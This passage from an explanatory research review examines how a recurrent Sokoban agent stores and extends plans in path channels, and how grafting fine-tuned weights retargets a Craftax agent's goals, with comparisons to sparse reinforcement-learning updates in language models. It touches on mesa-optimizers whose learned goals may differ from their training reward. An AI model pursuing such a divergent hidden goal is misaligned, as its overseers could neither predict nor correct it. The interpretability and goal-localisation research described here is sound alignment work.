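To test whether the path channels hold the agent's plan, the researchers set each channel's stored value to zero and recomputed it from a single observation, so that the channel could still respond to the board but not retain anything from earlier steps. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the 37 other channels. Part of the gap could come from the larger number of path channels, so they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3 percent. The agent clearly relies on moves it has stored. But losing a plain list of directions would do just as much harm, so the experiment doesn't show that the stored numbers rate the moves.

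In a second test, the researchers edited channels at 10,000 moments of play to change the agent's next action. The table gives their success rates and the best results that Taufeeque and colleagues had obtained on the same network with linear probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action channels | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Grid next action channels | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
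| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box path channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent path channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Probe for agent moves | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

The top two rows provide little evidence about planning, because those channels come just before the output and editing them is close to overwriting the logits. The box path channels provide more, since their effect has to pass through the network's remaining computation. The agent path channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was pushing one.

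*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* takes the lower probe scores as a sign that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. That fits the results for agent moves, but for box moves the margins of error overlap. The probe figures are best cases because they count an edit as successful if it could send the box in at least one of the other three directions without obviously trapping it. Averaged over individual directions, the box probe succeeded 49.3 percent of the time and the agent probe 7.1 percent.

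All of these interventions were on one trained network. The researchers also labeled channels automatically and inspected the kernels in four other networks, trained from different random starting points. Each had between 28 and 36 path and next-action channels, and their averaged kernels showed the same forward and backward spreading. Most also had clear competition between directions. So this training seems to produce the structure regularly, although the averages are tidier than the individual kernels, many of which shift the pattern or add a square or two.

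### The earlier probe studies

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already found plans in a separately trained DRC(3,3) agent. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, and it did far better than a baseline probe that received the raw observation. When Thomas Bush made the same comparison in the Craftax agent, the two kinds of probe had performed equally well.

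Bush and his co-authors then steered the Sokoban agent by adding the probes' vectors to its activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one and tried to make the agent choose the long one. This worked in 90.1 to 98.8 percent of levels, depending on the layer, when the route was for the agent itself, and in 56.2 to 80.6 percent when it was for a box. Random vectors of similar size worked at most about a third of the time.

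The same simple method worked on this game-playing agent, which did have a plan, so the failed steering in Craftax is somewhat more informative than the language-model experiments suggested. But Sokoban may be an unusually easy case. The agent's plan sits in individual channels, so the direction used to read a move is likely to be close to the one used to write it. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues needed a more precise edit to get an effect on difficult levels. They raised the score for the chosen direction of movement to a set value and reset the others to zero.

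The probe studies could show that a plan existed and that it improved with thinking time, but it was harder to tell how the network made the plan. Bush and colleagues inferred from the growth of the decoded arrows that the network searches from both ends, and analysis of the kernels later confirmed this. Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no sign of simultaneous plans and no mechanism for comparing them. Later work on the level with two equal paths found both, though the numbers being compared there are not predictions of value in any ordinary sense.

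### Stronger kernels carry paths further

Because the kernels spread paths by a fixed amount at each update, their strength should limit how far a path can reach. The original network fails on large boards because activations fade after about 10 to 15 squares. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by a constant, without any retraining, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, four times as wide as its training boards. (The network's own output layers only accept a 10-by-10 board, so a small probe chose the actions instead.)

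*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the scaling factor as 1.4 in its main text, but its appendix reports that 1.2 was enough for the 40-by-40 level and that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while other activations changed chaotically. The paper also describes the edit as scaling up the path extension kernels, but the edit that worked scaled a broader set of hidden-state kernels. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. The experiment supports the idea that kernel strength determines how far a plan reaches, but it doesn't isolate the kernels that extend the plan.

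The edit also changes the agent's skill but not its preferences. The agent still tries to get boxes onto targets, but it can do so over longer distances.

### Where the preference for short paths is

The researchers suggest that path activations resemble a Q function. The comparison is reasonable. Each activation corresponds to pushing a box in a given direction from a given square. Targets raise the activation, obstacles lower it, and both effects spread along the path, much as reward does in Q-learning. The network then selects the direction with the strongest activation.

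A true Q function would also depend on the length of the path. Suppose one box is left, every step is a push, and the agent can choose a route of 7 or 13 pushes. With the rewards above and the discount factor of 0.97 used in training, the first push is worth about 8.5 on the short route and 6.5 on the long one. The researchers concede that path activations don't behave like this. The activations don't appear to be smaller when more steps remain, and they include no visible penalty for each step.

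Yet the agent usually takes the shorter path. The researchers attribute this to the limited speed at which paths grow from the box and the target. A short path normally joins up first, and the winner-takes-all kernels then strengthen it and suppress its rivals. To test this, they took a level with routes of length 7 and 13 and wrote both into the network's starting activations, each with two squares missing. Both paths joined up, and the network chose the longer one because straight extension made its activation stronger. When the long path was missing three squares and the short one two, the network chose the short path. This is only one level, but an agent that compared the lengths of finished routes should have chosen the short path both times.

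The activations represent which moves belong to a promising route, while the preference among valid routes comes largely from how the kernels extend them. A probe for route length in the path channels could therefore fail even though the agent reliably avoids long routes. Training determined how strongly paths extend and compete, but some of the preference may not depend on learned weights, because the design limits any 3-by-3 kernel to moving information one square at a time.

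Other experiments fit this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's activations to force it onto a poor route and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. The edit had replaced the current plan but left the weights that produce plans unchanged. The winner-takes-all kernels also strengthen "down" slightly more than "right", which breaks ties in favour of going down, although nothing in the reward favours that direction.

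The critic estimates the return, including step costs. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to predict its output almost perfectly from the activations of the whole board. They suspected that the probe was just counting the squares the agent would step on, a number that nearly determines the return. They also looked for separate values attached to rival plans and found none.

### Whether this is a learned optimiser

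In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that uses internal reasoning to pursue a goal, which may differ from the one its training rewarded. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the Sokoban agent as proof that there are mesa-optimizers that act in an environment, and describes the path activations as the agent's learned value function. On this view, the missing step cost is a harmless example of a learned value that differs from the training reward.

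In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, an early talk on the project, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the researchers and a member of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, guessed that the network would contain candidate plans and evaluations of them. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, he said he had started from the idea that, even if nobody could understand how a network imagines the future, it should have a number for each option and pick the best. By then he was less sure that planning had to look like this. The competing numbers in the Sokoban agent belong to moves on particular squares, and it has no single number for how good a whole plan is.

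Whether the agent counts as an optimiser therefore depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. The agent generates several partial plans and predicts some outcomes, such as where a push takes a box and whether a wall is in the way. But it favours whichever path connects first and most strongly, which is only a rough proxy for value. The claim that it is a learned optimiser seems fair to me in this limited sense, but the term "value function" implies more than the evidence supports.

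A better comparison might be with the reachability table in the path-finding transformers. Like that table, the Sokoban agent's path activations reveal more about whether a route exists than about how long it is. However, the agent computes this anew for every level, with kernels that apply the same rules everywhere.

The kernels as a group are hard to describe as a set of reflexes, although a single kernel is little more than one, since it only continues a path from one square to the next. Chained together, they respond to a wall many squares away, and after the scaling edit they still worked on boards far larger than any in training. Bush and colleagues also show the agent forming plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appear or vanish partway through. Handling such changed consequences and new situations distinguishes an evaluation from a set of habits.

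The agent's evaluation has gaps. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues watched the agent put a box on a target, push it off to make room for a second box, and then keep swapping the two until time ran out. Each swap earns a reward of 1, loses 1 and takes several steps. An agent that added up the rewards of its whole plan would stop, but one that mainly looks for an open route from each box to a target might not. The researchers also can't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan.

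### Why one kind of goal is not enough

The task in every Sokoban level is to get the boxes onto the targets. The targets' positions vary between levels, but they belong to the state s in Q(s, a, g) rather than the goal g. The agent's activations represent where the targets are, and its encoder kernels make it start paths there. The maze agent had the same division, with the cheese's position in the activations and the agent's attraction to it probably in the weights. Writing a false target into the activations might send a box to the wrong square, but the agent would still be putting boxes on what it represents as targets.

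Garriga-Alonso's interpretability work on Sokoban grew out of an earlier project on a network that solved mazes by filling in dead ends until only the route remained. The write-up, *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it could connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals was too limited to reveal much about more capable systems. The Sokoban agent is more sophisticated, but its range of goals is similarly narrow. In the AXRP interview, Garriga-Alonso said that training had selected it quite strongly for the one goal of solving levels.

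As a result, nobody can tell from ordinary play whether the kernels could serve another goal. The forward and backward kernels look reusable, since knowing where a push takes a box would help with any task that involves moving boxes. If so, redirecting the agent might require changing only the encoder kernels that start paths at targets. An experimenter could test this by making those kernels start paths at, for example, squares beside a wall and seeing whether the agent pushed boxes there. But the walls, the pruning and the competition between directions have only worked together on one task, and may depend on its details in ways that solving more levels would never expose. The two kernel edits described here don't settle the question because neither changed the agent's goal; one removed the competition between two directions, and the other made paths reach further.

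## Fine-tuning on new rewards and transplanting the changed weights

A researcher can look for weights that determine an agent's goal by retraining the agent on a different reward and seeing which weights change. If copying a few of the changed weights into the original agent makes it pursue the new reward, they are enough to redirect it, whatever they compute. Thomas Bush tried this on his Craftax agent after finding no goal variable in its activations.

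### The procedure

The method starts from a trained network, the base agent, with weights $\theta_{base}$, and a new reward, such as one point for each cow killed. The project page, *Searching for Goals*, describes these steps:

1. Train the base agent further on the new reward, with a heavy penalty on changes to its weights. Call the resulting weights $\theta_{ft}$.
2. Rank the weights by how far they moved, $|\theta_{ft} - \theta_{base}|$.
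3. Copy the top k into the base agent and leave the rest as they were.
4. Run the edited agent and measure its average return under the new reward, for several values of k.

The penalty applies to the absolute size of each change, so the first step roughly maximises

$$J_{new}(\theta) - \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j - \theta_{base,j}|$$

where $J_{new}$ is the expected return under the new reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight moves only if moving it raises the return faster than λ. Suppose that moving three weights would raise the return at rates of 5, 2 and 0.5 to begin with, and that each rate drops by 1 for every unit the weight moves. With λ = 1, the weights move by 4, 1 and 0. If the penalty were half the square of each change, they would move by 2.5, 1 and 0.25. An absolute penalty therefore tends to leave many weights where they were, which makes a short list of changed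 weights more likely.

The third step is called grafting. It combines the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{graft} = \gamma \odot \theta_{ft} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{base}$$

The mask γ is 1 for each weight to copy and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry.

In the toy agent with separate links, the fixed scores for attacking a cow, mining coal and wandering were 2, 0 and 0.5. Suppose fine-tuning on coal changes these weights to 1.8, 3 and 0.5. The link from coal to mining changes the most, and copying only that weight into the original agent gives scores of 2, 3 and 0.5, so the agent mines.

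### An earlier attempt to isolate an objective

Before Bush, the alignment researcher Arun Jose tried to find a small agent's objective by comparing its weights under two rewards. He trained the agent for a long time on reward A so it would know its environment well, then trained it on reward B in the same environment. He hoped the second training would mainly change what the agent was trying to do, since it had little left to learn about the environment.

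Jose came to doubt the assumption behind this, that the agent works out its actions at run time from an objective and its knowledge of the environment. If training adjusts the policy directly, as in the toy agent with separate links, the update contains new behaviour and may not contain an objective.

He then tried subtracting the update from the first agent:

$$\theta_{B^*} = \theta_A - (\theta_B - \theta_A)$$

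If the update pushed the agent towards reward B, subtracting the update might make the agent minimise B. Subtraction would also damage the agent's general competence, which could hide this effect, so Jose briefly retrained the resulting agent on reward A. He saw no sign that it was minimising B.

In retrospect, he thought he had wrongly assumed that the reward the agent pursues depends linearly on the weights. Suppose a network with two weights in a row, u and v, scores mining as u × v when coal is in reach. Both weights start at 1, and fine-tuning on coal raises them to 3, so the score goes from 1 to 9. Subtracting the same update from the original weights makes both −1, but their product is still 1, so the agent's preference for mining is unchanged.

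*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) found that subtracting a fine-tuning update from other networks made them worse at the corresponding task without substantially changing their performance on control tasks. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) compared updates from a short fine-tune on 200 images and a longer one on up to 2,500. Subtracting the longer one reduced performance more on the target task, but also on the control tasks. Losing an ability is different from reversing an objective, though. An agent that could no longer mine would collect little coal, whereas an agent with a reversed objective would actively avoid it.

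Jose also listed other changes that could obscure a change of objective. During the second round of training, the agent might refine its knowledge of some parts of the environment, store that knowledge more compactly, or learn a new way of reasoning. He suggested training copies of the agent on several unrelated rewards and combining their updates, so that the incidental changes would cancel out. A plain average might also cancel the changes of objective, since different rewards could push the same weight in opposite directions.

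His experiment was quick, and he acknowledged that he had not taken enough care to make the two rewards unrelated. He also came to doubt that a small agent must contain an objective that can be found, since it might be a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate.

Bush's procedure avoids some of these difficulties. The penalty discourages incidental changes, and grafting tests whether the selected weights produce the new behaviour without assuming that the reverse edit would produce the opposite behaviour. But the grafted weights can still transfer skill as well as preference.

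### Grafting in language models

Bush took the idea of grafting from work on language models. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has roughly 100 million weights, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. For each task, they looked for a small set of fine-tuned weights that, when copied into the original model, would give it most of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

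Grafting at most 0.01 percent of the weights, or fewer than 8,500, was enough to preserve most of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. With the larger training sets, average accuracy on tasks involving one sentence was 92 percent after full fine-tuning and 91.3 percent after grafting. On tasks involving two sentences, it was 84.3 percent after full fine-tuning and 80.9 percent after grafting. Every graft with these training sets kept more than 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. With the smaller training sets, three of the 13 grafts kept slightly less. GPT-2, another language model, needed grafts of 0.05 percent of its weights.

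The choice of weights mattered a great deal. Panigrahi and colleagues began with an initial mask, $\gamma_{base}$, containing the 0.001 percent of weights that had moved furthest. They then improved it by optimising a list of numbers S, one for each weight in the model:

$$\gamma = \gamma_{base} \odot (1-\sigma(S)) + (1-\gamma_{base}) \odot \sigma(S)$$

The function σ turns each number in S into a value between 0 and 1 that sets how far to reverse the initial choice for that weight. A value of 0 leaves the weight in or out of the mask as it was, and a value of 1 switches it. All the values start near 0, and about 100 steps of gradient descent then adjust S to reduce the grafted model's errors on the task. The fine-tuned and original weights don't change.

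The initial mask agreed with the final one on many weights, but for small grafts, choosing weights only by how far they had moved worked much less well than optimising the mask. This is directly relevant to Bush's experiment, because he ranked weights by how far they had moved and did not optimise the mask.

His penalty on weight changes may have compensated. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, they found no small grafts that worked well. Small grafts worked again once they added a penalty on the absolute size of weight changes. But this penalty is designed to concentrate the changes in few weights, which limits what we can learn about the base agent from how few weights changed.

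When Panigrahi and colleagues tested models on data quite different from their training data, the grafted versions often did about 5 percent better than the fully fine-tuned ones. The weights left out of the grafts may have held details specific to the training set. The researchers also started from the original model and trained only the weights in a graft, which worked about as well as copying them or slightly better. A graft is therefore one set of weights that is sufficient for a task, but other sets may be sufficient too.

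### The Craftax agent and its twelve new rewards

Bush wanted to know whether grafting could change the goal an agent pursues, whereas the language-model experiments were about skills. Craftax suits this question because it rewards many different activities. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the player has to survive, fight, gather materials and make tools across nine floors that change each episode. It has 65 achievements, each rewarded only the first time the player completes it in an episode. Easy achievements are worth 1 and the hardest are worth 8. The player also loses 0.1 for each point of damage and gains 0.1 for each point recovered.

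Bush's agent receives a list of numbers describing its surroundings, inventory and health, rather than a picture. In the version of Craftax that Matthews and colleagues recommend for research, this list has 8,268 entries and the player has 43 actions. Bush trained his five-million-weight transformer for 1 billion steps with PPO, an actor-critic method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

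He followed a setup from *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*, a public codebase whose transformer outperformed the methods in the original *Craftax* paper. That transformer reached the third floor and completed several advanced achievements. Such an agent is therefore good at Craftax by the standards of its time but far from finishing the game.

He then fine-tuned it separately on twelve new rewards, for 50 million steps each.

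| New reward | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Kill cows, snails, zombies or skeletons (four rewards) | Nothing, though weapons help |
| Make torches or arrows (two rewards) | A crafting table and wood, plus coal for torches or stone for arrows |
| Gather wood | Nothing |
| Gather stone | A wood pickaxe |
| Gather coal or iron (two rewards) | A stone pickaxe |
| Place stone on water or on lava (two rewards) | Stone, and water or lava to place it on |

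Ten of these match achievements in the ordinary game. Placing stone on water or lava doesn't, but it helps the agent get around. Bush chose activities that had already been useful because he thought the agent might have them as goals.

This choice makes the experiment easier to pass. The base agent had probably learned to do most of these things, but the ordinary reward gave it nothing for repeating an achievement. Under the new rewards, as Bush describes them, every cow or piece of coal seems to earn reward. Fine-tuning may therefore have mostly made the agent repeat familiar behaviour. It could also have improved the behaviour itself, since 50 million steps is a lot of practice when one of the two Craftax benchmarks allows only 1 million steps to learn the whole game.

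### A small part of the network is enough

For each new reward, Bush copied different numbers of fine-tuned weights into the base agent and averaged its return over 1,000 episodes. Depending on the reward, copying between 500 and 50,000 weights (0.01 to 1 percent of the network) made the base agent perform as well as the fully fine-tuned agent. His example episodes with 50,000 copied weights show agents making torches, placing stone on water and killing cows.

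To make a torch, the agent has to collect wood and coal and bring them to a crafting table, so a graft can evidently produce behaviour that takes several steps. The agent may not plan those steps in advance, however. It can observe its inventory, so each step could trigger the next without a plan. The ordinary game had also rewarded torch-making, so the agent had probably learned much of the sequence before the graft.

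All of these returns are under the new rewards, so they don't show how specific the edits are. A graft for killing cows might work partly by making the agent better at staying alive, which would also raise its return for gathering wood. Work on editing other models often includes a control for such side effects. For example, *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) requires the model to keep at least 95 percent of its performance on a control task when another task is subtracted. For the Craftax agent, the obvious controls would be its return under the ordinary reward and under the other eleven new rewards.

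Panigrahi and colleagues ran this kind of test on a language model they had fine-tuned on eight tasks at once. A graft for one task improved performance on that task and a few closely related ones, but not on the rest. If the Craftax grafts showed the same pattern, it would be much harder to attribute their effects to a general improvement in play.

### Overlap between goals and between training runs

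For each pair of rewards, Bush also counted how many of the 25,000 most-changed weights, or 0.5 percent of the network, were shared. Two random sets of that size would share about 125 weights. He found notable overlap between goals, in a pattern that made intuitive sense to him. For instance, hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, which both require exploring, fighting and staying alive, shared many weights.

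The overlap suggests that the grafts include skills as well as preferences. If the weights for hunting zombies determined only how attractive zombies are, we wouldn't particularly expect them to overlap with the weights for hunting skeletons. The shared weights could instead improve the agent's fighting or make it look for enemies in general. The pattern was weaker in language models, where grafts for different tasks overlapped very little and grafts for similar tasks, such as two kinds of sentiment classification, overlapped slightly more.

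To check that the changed weights weren't accidental, Bush fine-tuned the same base agent five times on each reward, using different random seeds for the environment. He then counted the weights that were among the 2,500 most changed in all five runs, and did the same for the 25,000 most changed. Both overlaps were significant. If each run had picked 25,000 weights at random, the expected number common to all five would be about 0.00002.

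Bush took this as evidence that at least some of the weights correspond to the rewarded task. The result rules out random selection, but some weights may move a lot under almost any reward, for example because they connect to neurons with unusually large activations. Such weights would appear in all five runs without being specific to cows or coal. A more informative test would compare the overlap between two runs on the same reward with the overlap between two runs on different rewards. The published overlaps don't allow this comparison directly, because a weight counts as shared between rewards if it appears in two lists, but as shared between seeds only if it appears in all five.

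All five runs also began from the same trained agent. They show that fine-tuning this agent tends to change the same weights, but not whether a Craftax agent trained from a different starting point would have equivalent weights.

### Grafting two goals at once

If each goal has its own weights, it should be possible to install two goals together. Bush copied the most-changed weights for two rewards into the base agent, and where both lists included the same weight, he used the average of its two fine-tuned values. He measured how much of the first graft's benefit survived:

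$$\text{retained} = \frac{R_{both} - R_{base}}{R_{main} - R_{base}}$$

All three returns R are for the main goal. In a made-up example, if the base agent killed 2 cows per episode, the agent with only the cow graft killed 10, and the agent with both grafts killed 8, the retained share would be 6 of the 8 extra kills, or 75 percent. Bush ran the test with 2,500 and with 25,000 weights per goal and found that, for the most part, the agent pursued both goals.

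The retained share could fall below 100 percent even if the two sets of weights didn't interfere with each other, because the agent has limited time in an episode and time spent on coal leaves less for cows. But averaging can also cause interference. If a weight starts at 0.2 and moves to 0.6 for cows but to −0.2 for coal, the average is 0.2, so both changes disappear.

Grafts for language models also combine fairly well. When Panigrahi and colleagues joined the grafts for several tasks, the resulting model kept around 70 percent of the accuracy gains on those tasks, and around 80 percent after ten further steps of optimisation. This was an easier case because all the grafts came from a single model trained on every task, so any weight included in two grafts had the same value in both.

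Successfully combining weight changes is weaker evidence for separate goal modules than it may seem. *Rewarded soups* (2023) fine-tuned copies of the same network on different rewards, then took weighted averages of all their weights. Across language, image and simulated movement tasks, the averaged networks gave useful compromises between the rewards, without anyone first having to find a separate part of the network for each reward. When two agents start from the same weights and stay close to them, their changes may combine well even if neither set forms a distinct circuit. Bush's penalty kept the weights close to their starting point, which probably helped.

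### Bush's interpretation

In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, Bush calls his results inconclusive on whether the agent contains goal information that could be used to control it. He finds it plausible that the grafted weights are goal weights in his sense, and that fine-tuning strengthens or weakens some of their evaluations. But he still thinks the agent is more likely to rely on reflexes than on long-term planning, and says it has "goal-conditioned reflexes" that can be at least partly retargeted.

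The experiments are consistent with this, but they don't test it directly against planning. Bush didn't change an action's consequences, for example by making coal impossible to reach, and check whether the agent's choices changed too. He seems to prefer reflexes mainly because they are enough to explain what he saw and because his probes found no goal information beyond what can be inferred from the observation.

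He also concludes that the agent has no common set of goal weights that someone could aim at any target. Each graft came from training on a particular reward, and all twelve rewards involved things the agent had already done or was likely to have found useful. The method can't be used to specify a new goal directly and insert it without that training, which seriously limits its use for retargeting an agent to an arbitrary goal, as Wentworth proposed.

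The evidence against a common evaluator inside the agent is less clear. In the outcome weigher with fixed importances for cows and coal, fine-tuning on cows would change one of these numbers and fine-tuning on coal would change the other. The two grafts would share no weights and would work well together, even though both numbers feed into the same evaluation. We would therefore expect separate sets of changed weights from either separate reflexes or a shared evaluator that stores its preferences as separate numbers.

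Bush suggests that his method's dependence on familiar goals might matter less for agents built on language models, because these models are trained on so much text that they may already have learned goals about almost anything a developer would want. This is speculation, and the language-model grafts don't directly support it, because they transferred the ability to classify sentences rather than a goal that an agent pursues over many steps.

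Bush presents the study as preliminary. He did it in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which trains new alignment researchers, and published it as a blog post without peer review. It covers one base agent in one game, and as of October 2026 no one appears to have published a replication. The closest recent work is *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), which trains Craftax agents for many separate goals and reports success rates for each, though the agents never achieve many of the goals in the full game. If such an agent receives its goal as an input, researchers know in advance that it has a goal variable. Running Bush's probes, steering and grafts on it would show whether his methods can find a goal variable in Craftax when one exists, and whether fine-tuning on a new reward changes how the network uses that variable or just adds new habits.

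## Whether the most-changed weights are an evaluation of actions

Grafting in a small share of the fine-tuned weights was enough to redirect Bush's Craftax agent, but this doesn't show that those weights evaluate actions. Fine-tuning changes whatever raises the reward, which may not be how the agent rates actions.

### Other ways a graft could raise the return

Suppose an agent's early layers respond to coal with a signal x between 0 and 1, which is weaker in a dark cave. A detector passes on only the part of the signal above 0.6, and the agent scores mining as

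$$z_{mine} = v\,\text{relu}(x - 0.6) + b$$

with v = 5 and b = 0. Wandering always scores 0.5. In a cave where x is 0.65, mining scores 0.25, so the agent walks past the coal. Any one of three edits would make it stop and mine.

| Edit | Mining score in the cave (x = 0.65) | Mining score with no coal (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 |
| Raise v from 5 to 20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Lower the detector's threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 | 1.25 | 0 |
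| Raise b from 0 to 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

Raising v strengthens the link from coal to mining, which is the closest of the three changes to a change in preference. Lowering the threshold lets the agent notice coal it used to miss. Raising b gives the agent a general bias towards mining, so it also swings its pickaxe when there is no coal. In a cave full of coal, each change would increase the return, which is the quantity Bush measured.

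A graft could also improve a general skill, such as staying alive, without changing these scores. Some of the copied weights may contribute nothing to mining if they were selected only because they change a lot under any reward.

More detailed observations could distinguish some of these cases. A bias would show up in scenes without coal, and a more sensitive detector should affect everything else that depends on seeing coal, such as making torches. Even if these checks supported v, the graft might have strengthened a reflex rather than an estimate of what mining leads to.

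### Why chance is too weak a baseline

The overlap between five runs on the same reward looks impressive in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* because the comparison is with random sampling. If a network has N weights and each of r runs picks k of them at random, the expected number that all the runs pick is

$$N\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^r$$

With N = 5,000,000 and k = 25,000, the expected number of shared weights is 125 for two runs (0.5 percent of either list) and about 0.000016 for five.

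But this calculation assumes that every weight is equally likely to be picked. If weight j makes the list with probability $p_j$ in each run, the expected number of weights common to r independent runs is the sum of $p_j^r$ over all weights. The probabilities must add up to k, and for a fixed total this sum is smallest when they are all equal. Uniform random sampling therefore gives the lowest possible expected overlap, and the expected overlap is higher if some weights are more prone to move than others.

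Runs can share far more of their most-changed weights than random sampling would predict, even if the shared weights have nothing to do with a particular goal. Suppose 50,000 of the weights each have a 40 percent chance of making the list of most-changed weights, whatever the reward, and the rest fill the remaining places at random. Two runs would then share about 8,000 weights, or 32 percent of each list. Five runs would share about 512, more than 30 million times the number expected from random sampling. A run on cows would share as many weights with a run on coal as with another run on cows.

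There is a simple reason for some weights to be more prone to move. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies the activation $h_j$ of one neuron and adds the result to the input of another, i. If $\delta_i$ is how fast the return rises with that input, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W_{ij}} = \mathbb{E}[\delta_i h_j]$$

where J is the expected return. Suppose $\delta_i$ is 0.3, and neuron i receives input from one neuron with an activation of 10 and another with an activation of 1. The return rises at a rate of 3 with the first weight and 0.3 with the second. Under Bush's penalty with λ = 1, only the first weight moves. The same weight would tend to move for any reward that depends on neuron i.

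### Small updates in language models

Reinforcement learning also changes few weights in language models, on tasks from following instructions to solving maths problems. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after this training, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Across seven training algorithms, between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights were unchanged, although nothing in the training explicitly favoured changing only a few. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

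Mukherjee and colleagues argue that few weights change mainly because the model is trained on text close to what it already produces. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left about 91 percent of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left less than 8 percent unchanged. Removing the usual penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour only lowered the share of unchanged weights from 69.8 to 68.8 percent.

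They also retrained two models from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed during full training. Average test scores were slightly higher than after full training, at 41.9 versus 40.3 percent for one model and 72.2 versus 69.8 percent for the other. So a small set of changed weights can be enough to reproduce the effects of training even when nobody has claimed that the set represents a goal.

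The same study measured how much the changed weights overlapped between runs. The table gives this overlap as the percentage of the smaller set of changed weights that the other run also changed. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows how far the overlap went from the chance level towards 100 percent.

| What differed between the runs | Overlap expected by chance (%) | Observed overlap (%) | Distance from chance to complete overlap (%) |
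|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7 | 60.5 | 38 |
| Training data | 36.7 | 67.1 | 48 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 23.0 | 59.1 | 47 |

Switching from general preference data to maths did not reduce the overlap, which it should have done if the overlap mainly reflected what the model was learning. Each row compares only two runs, and the last row uses a different base model, so the differences between rows may not mean much. The figures still show that overlap well above chance can occur between runs with quite different training data.

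Balashov's *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, but it repeats the earlier findings and figures so closely that it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It also gives the chance overlap between seeds as about 20 percent, while the table in Mukherjee and colleagues' paper gives 36.7 percent.

### Where the changes land

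*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the sparsity is partly an artefact of how the weights are stored. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that leaves gaps between the numbers it can represent. Neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart just above 1, but about 0.00006 apart near 0.01. Rounding therefore erases a training change of 0.0001 to a weight near 1, but not to a weight near 0.01.

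When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more changes would survive rounding, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite other work in which storing weights in a more precise 32-bit format had the same effect. But rounding doesn't explain why the surviving changes occur in many of the same weights across training runs. The researchers compared five models trained from one 1.5-billion-parameter base with different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, two runs both changed 55 to 60 percent of the weights that at least one of them changed, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. Two of the five models used the same kind of data mixture, so the runs were less varied than they could have been.

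Their explanation is that each training step keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was, and the structure of the pretrained weights steers the step towards directions that disturb the model least. The changes tended to avoid "principal weights", the largest entries in a simplified version of each weight matrix that keeps only its strongest patterns. They fell on small weights more often than expected by chance, an effect that rounding also encourages.

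To test the role of the existing weights, Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered parts of two layers in a model without changing what the network computed, then trained it again. In the altered layers, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance. In the untouched layers, it remained high. The positions of the changed weights therefore depend on how the weights represent the computation as well as on the computation itself. The reward may still matter, because the same functional change would alter different weights after a rotation. But the result makes a list of individual weights a doubtful way to describe an evaluation.

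Not all of this applies to Craftax. Bush's penalty on changes already favours sparse updates, so the language-model results aren't needed to explain why his grafts were small. Rounding is also unlikely to matter much, because he ranked weights by how far they moved rather than counting every stored value that differed. The explanation based on familiar data fits better, because his agent learned from its own episodes and its new rewards were mostly for things it could already do. Changes may also tend to land in the same places, since all his fine-tuning runs started from one trained network. However, a five-million-weight game agent may not have the same internal structure as a pretrained language model, so this remains a hypothesis about Craftax.

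### Storing a fact and editing it

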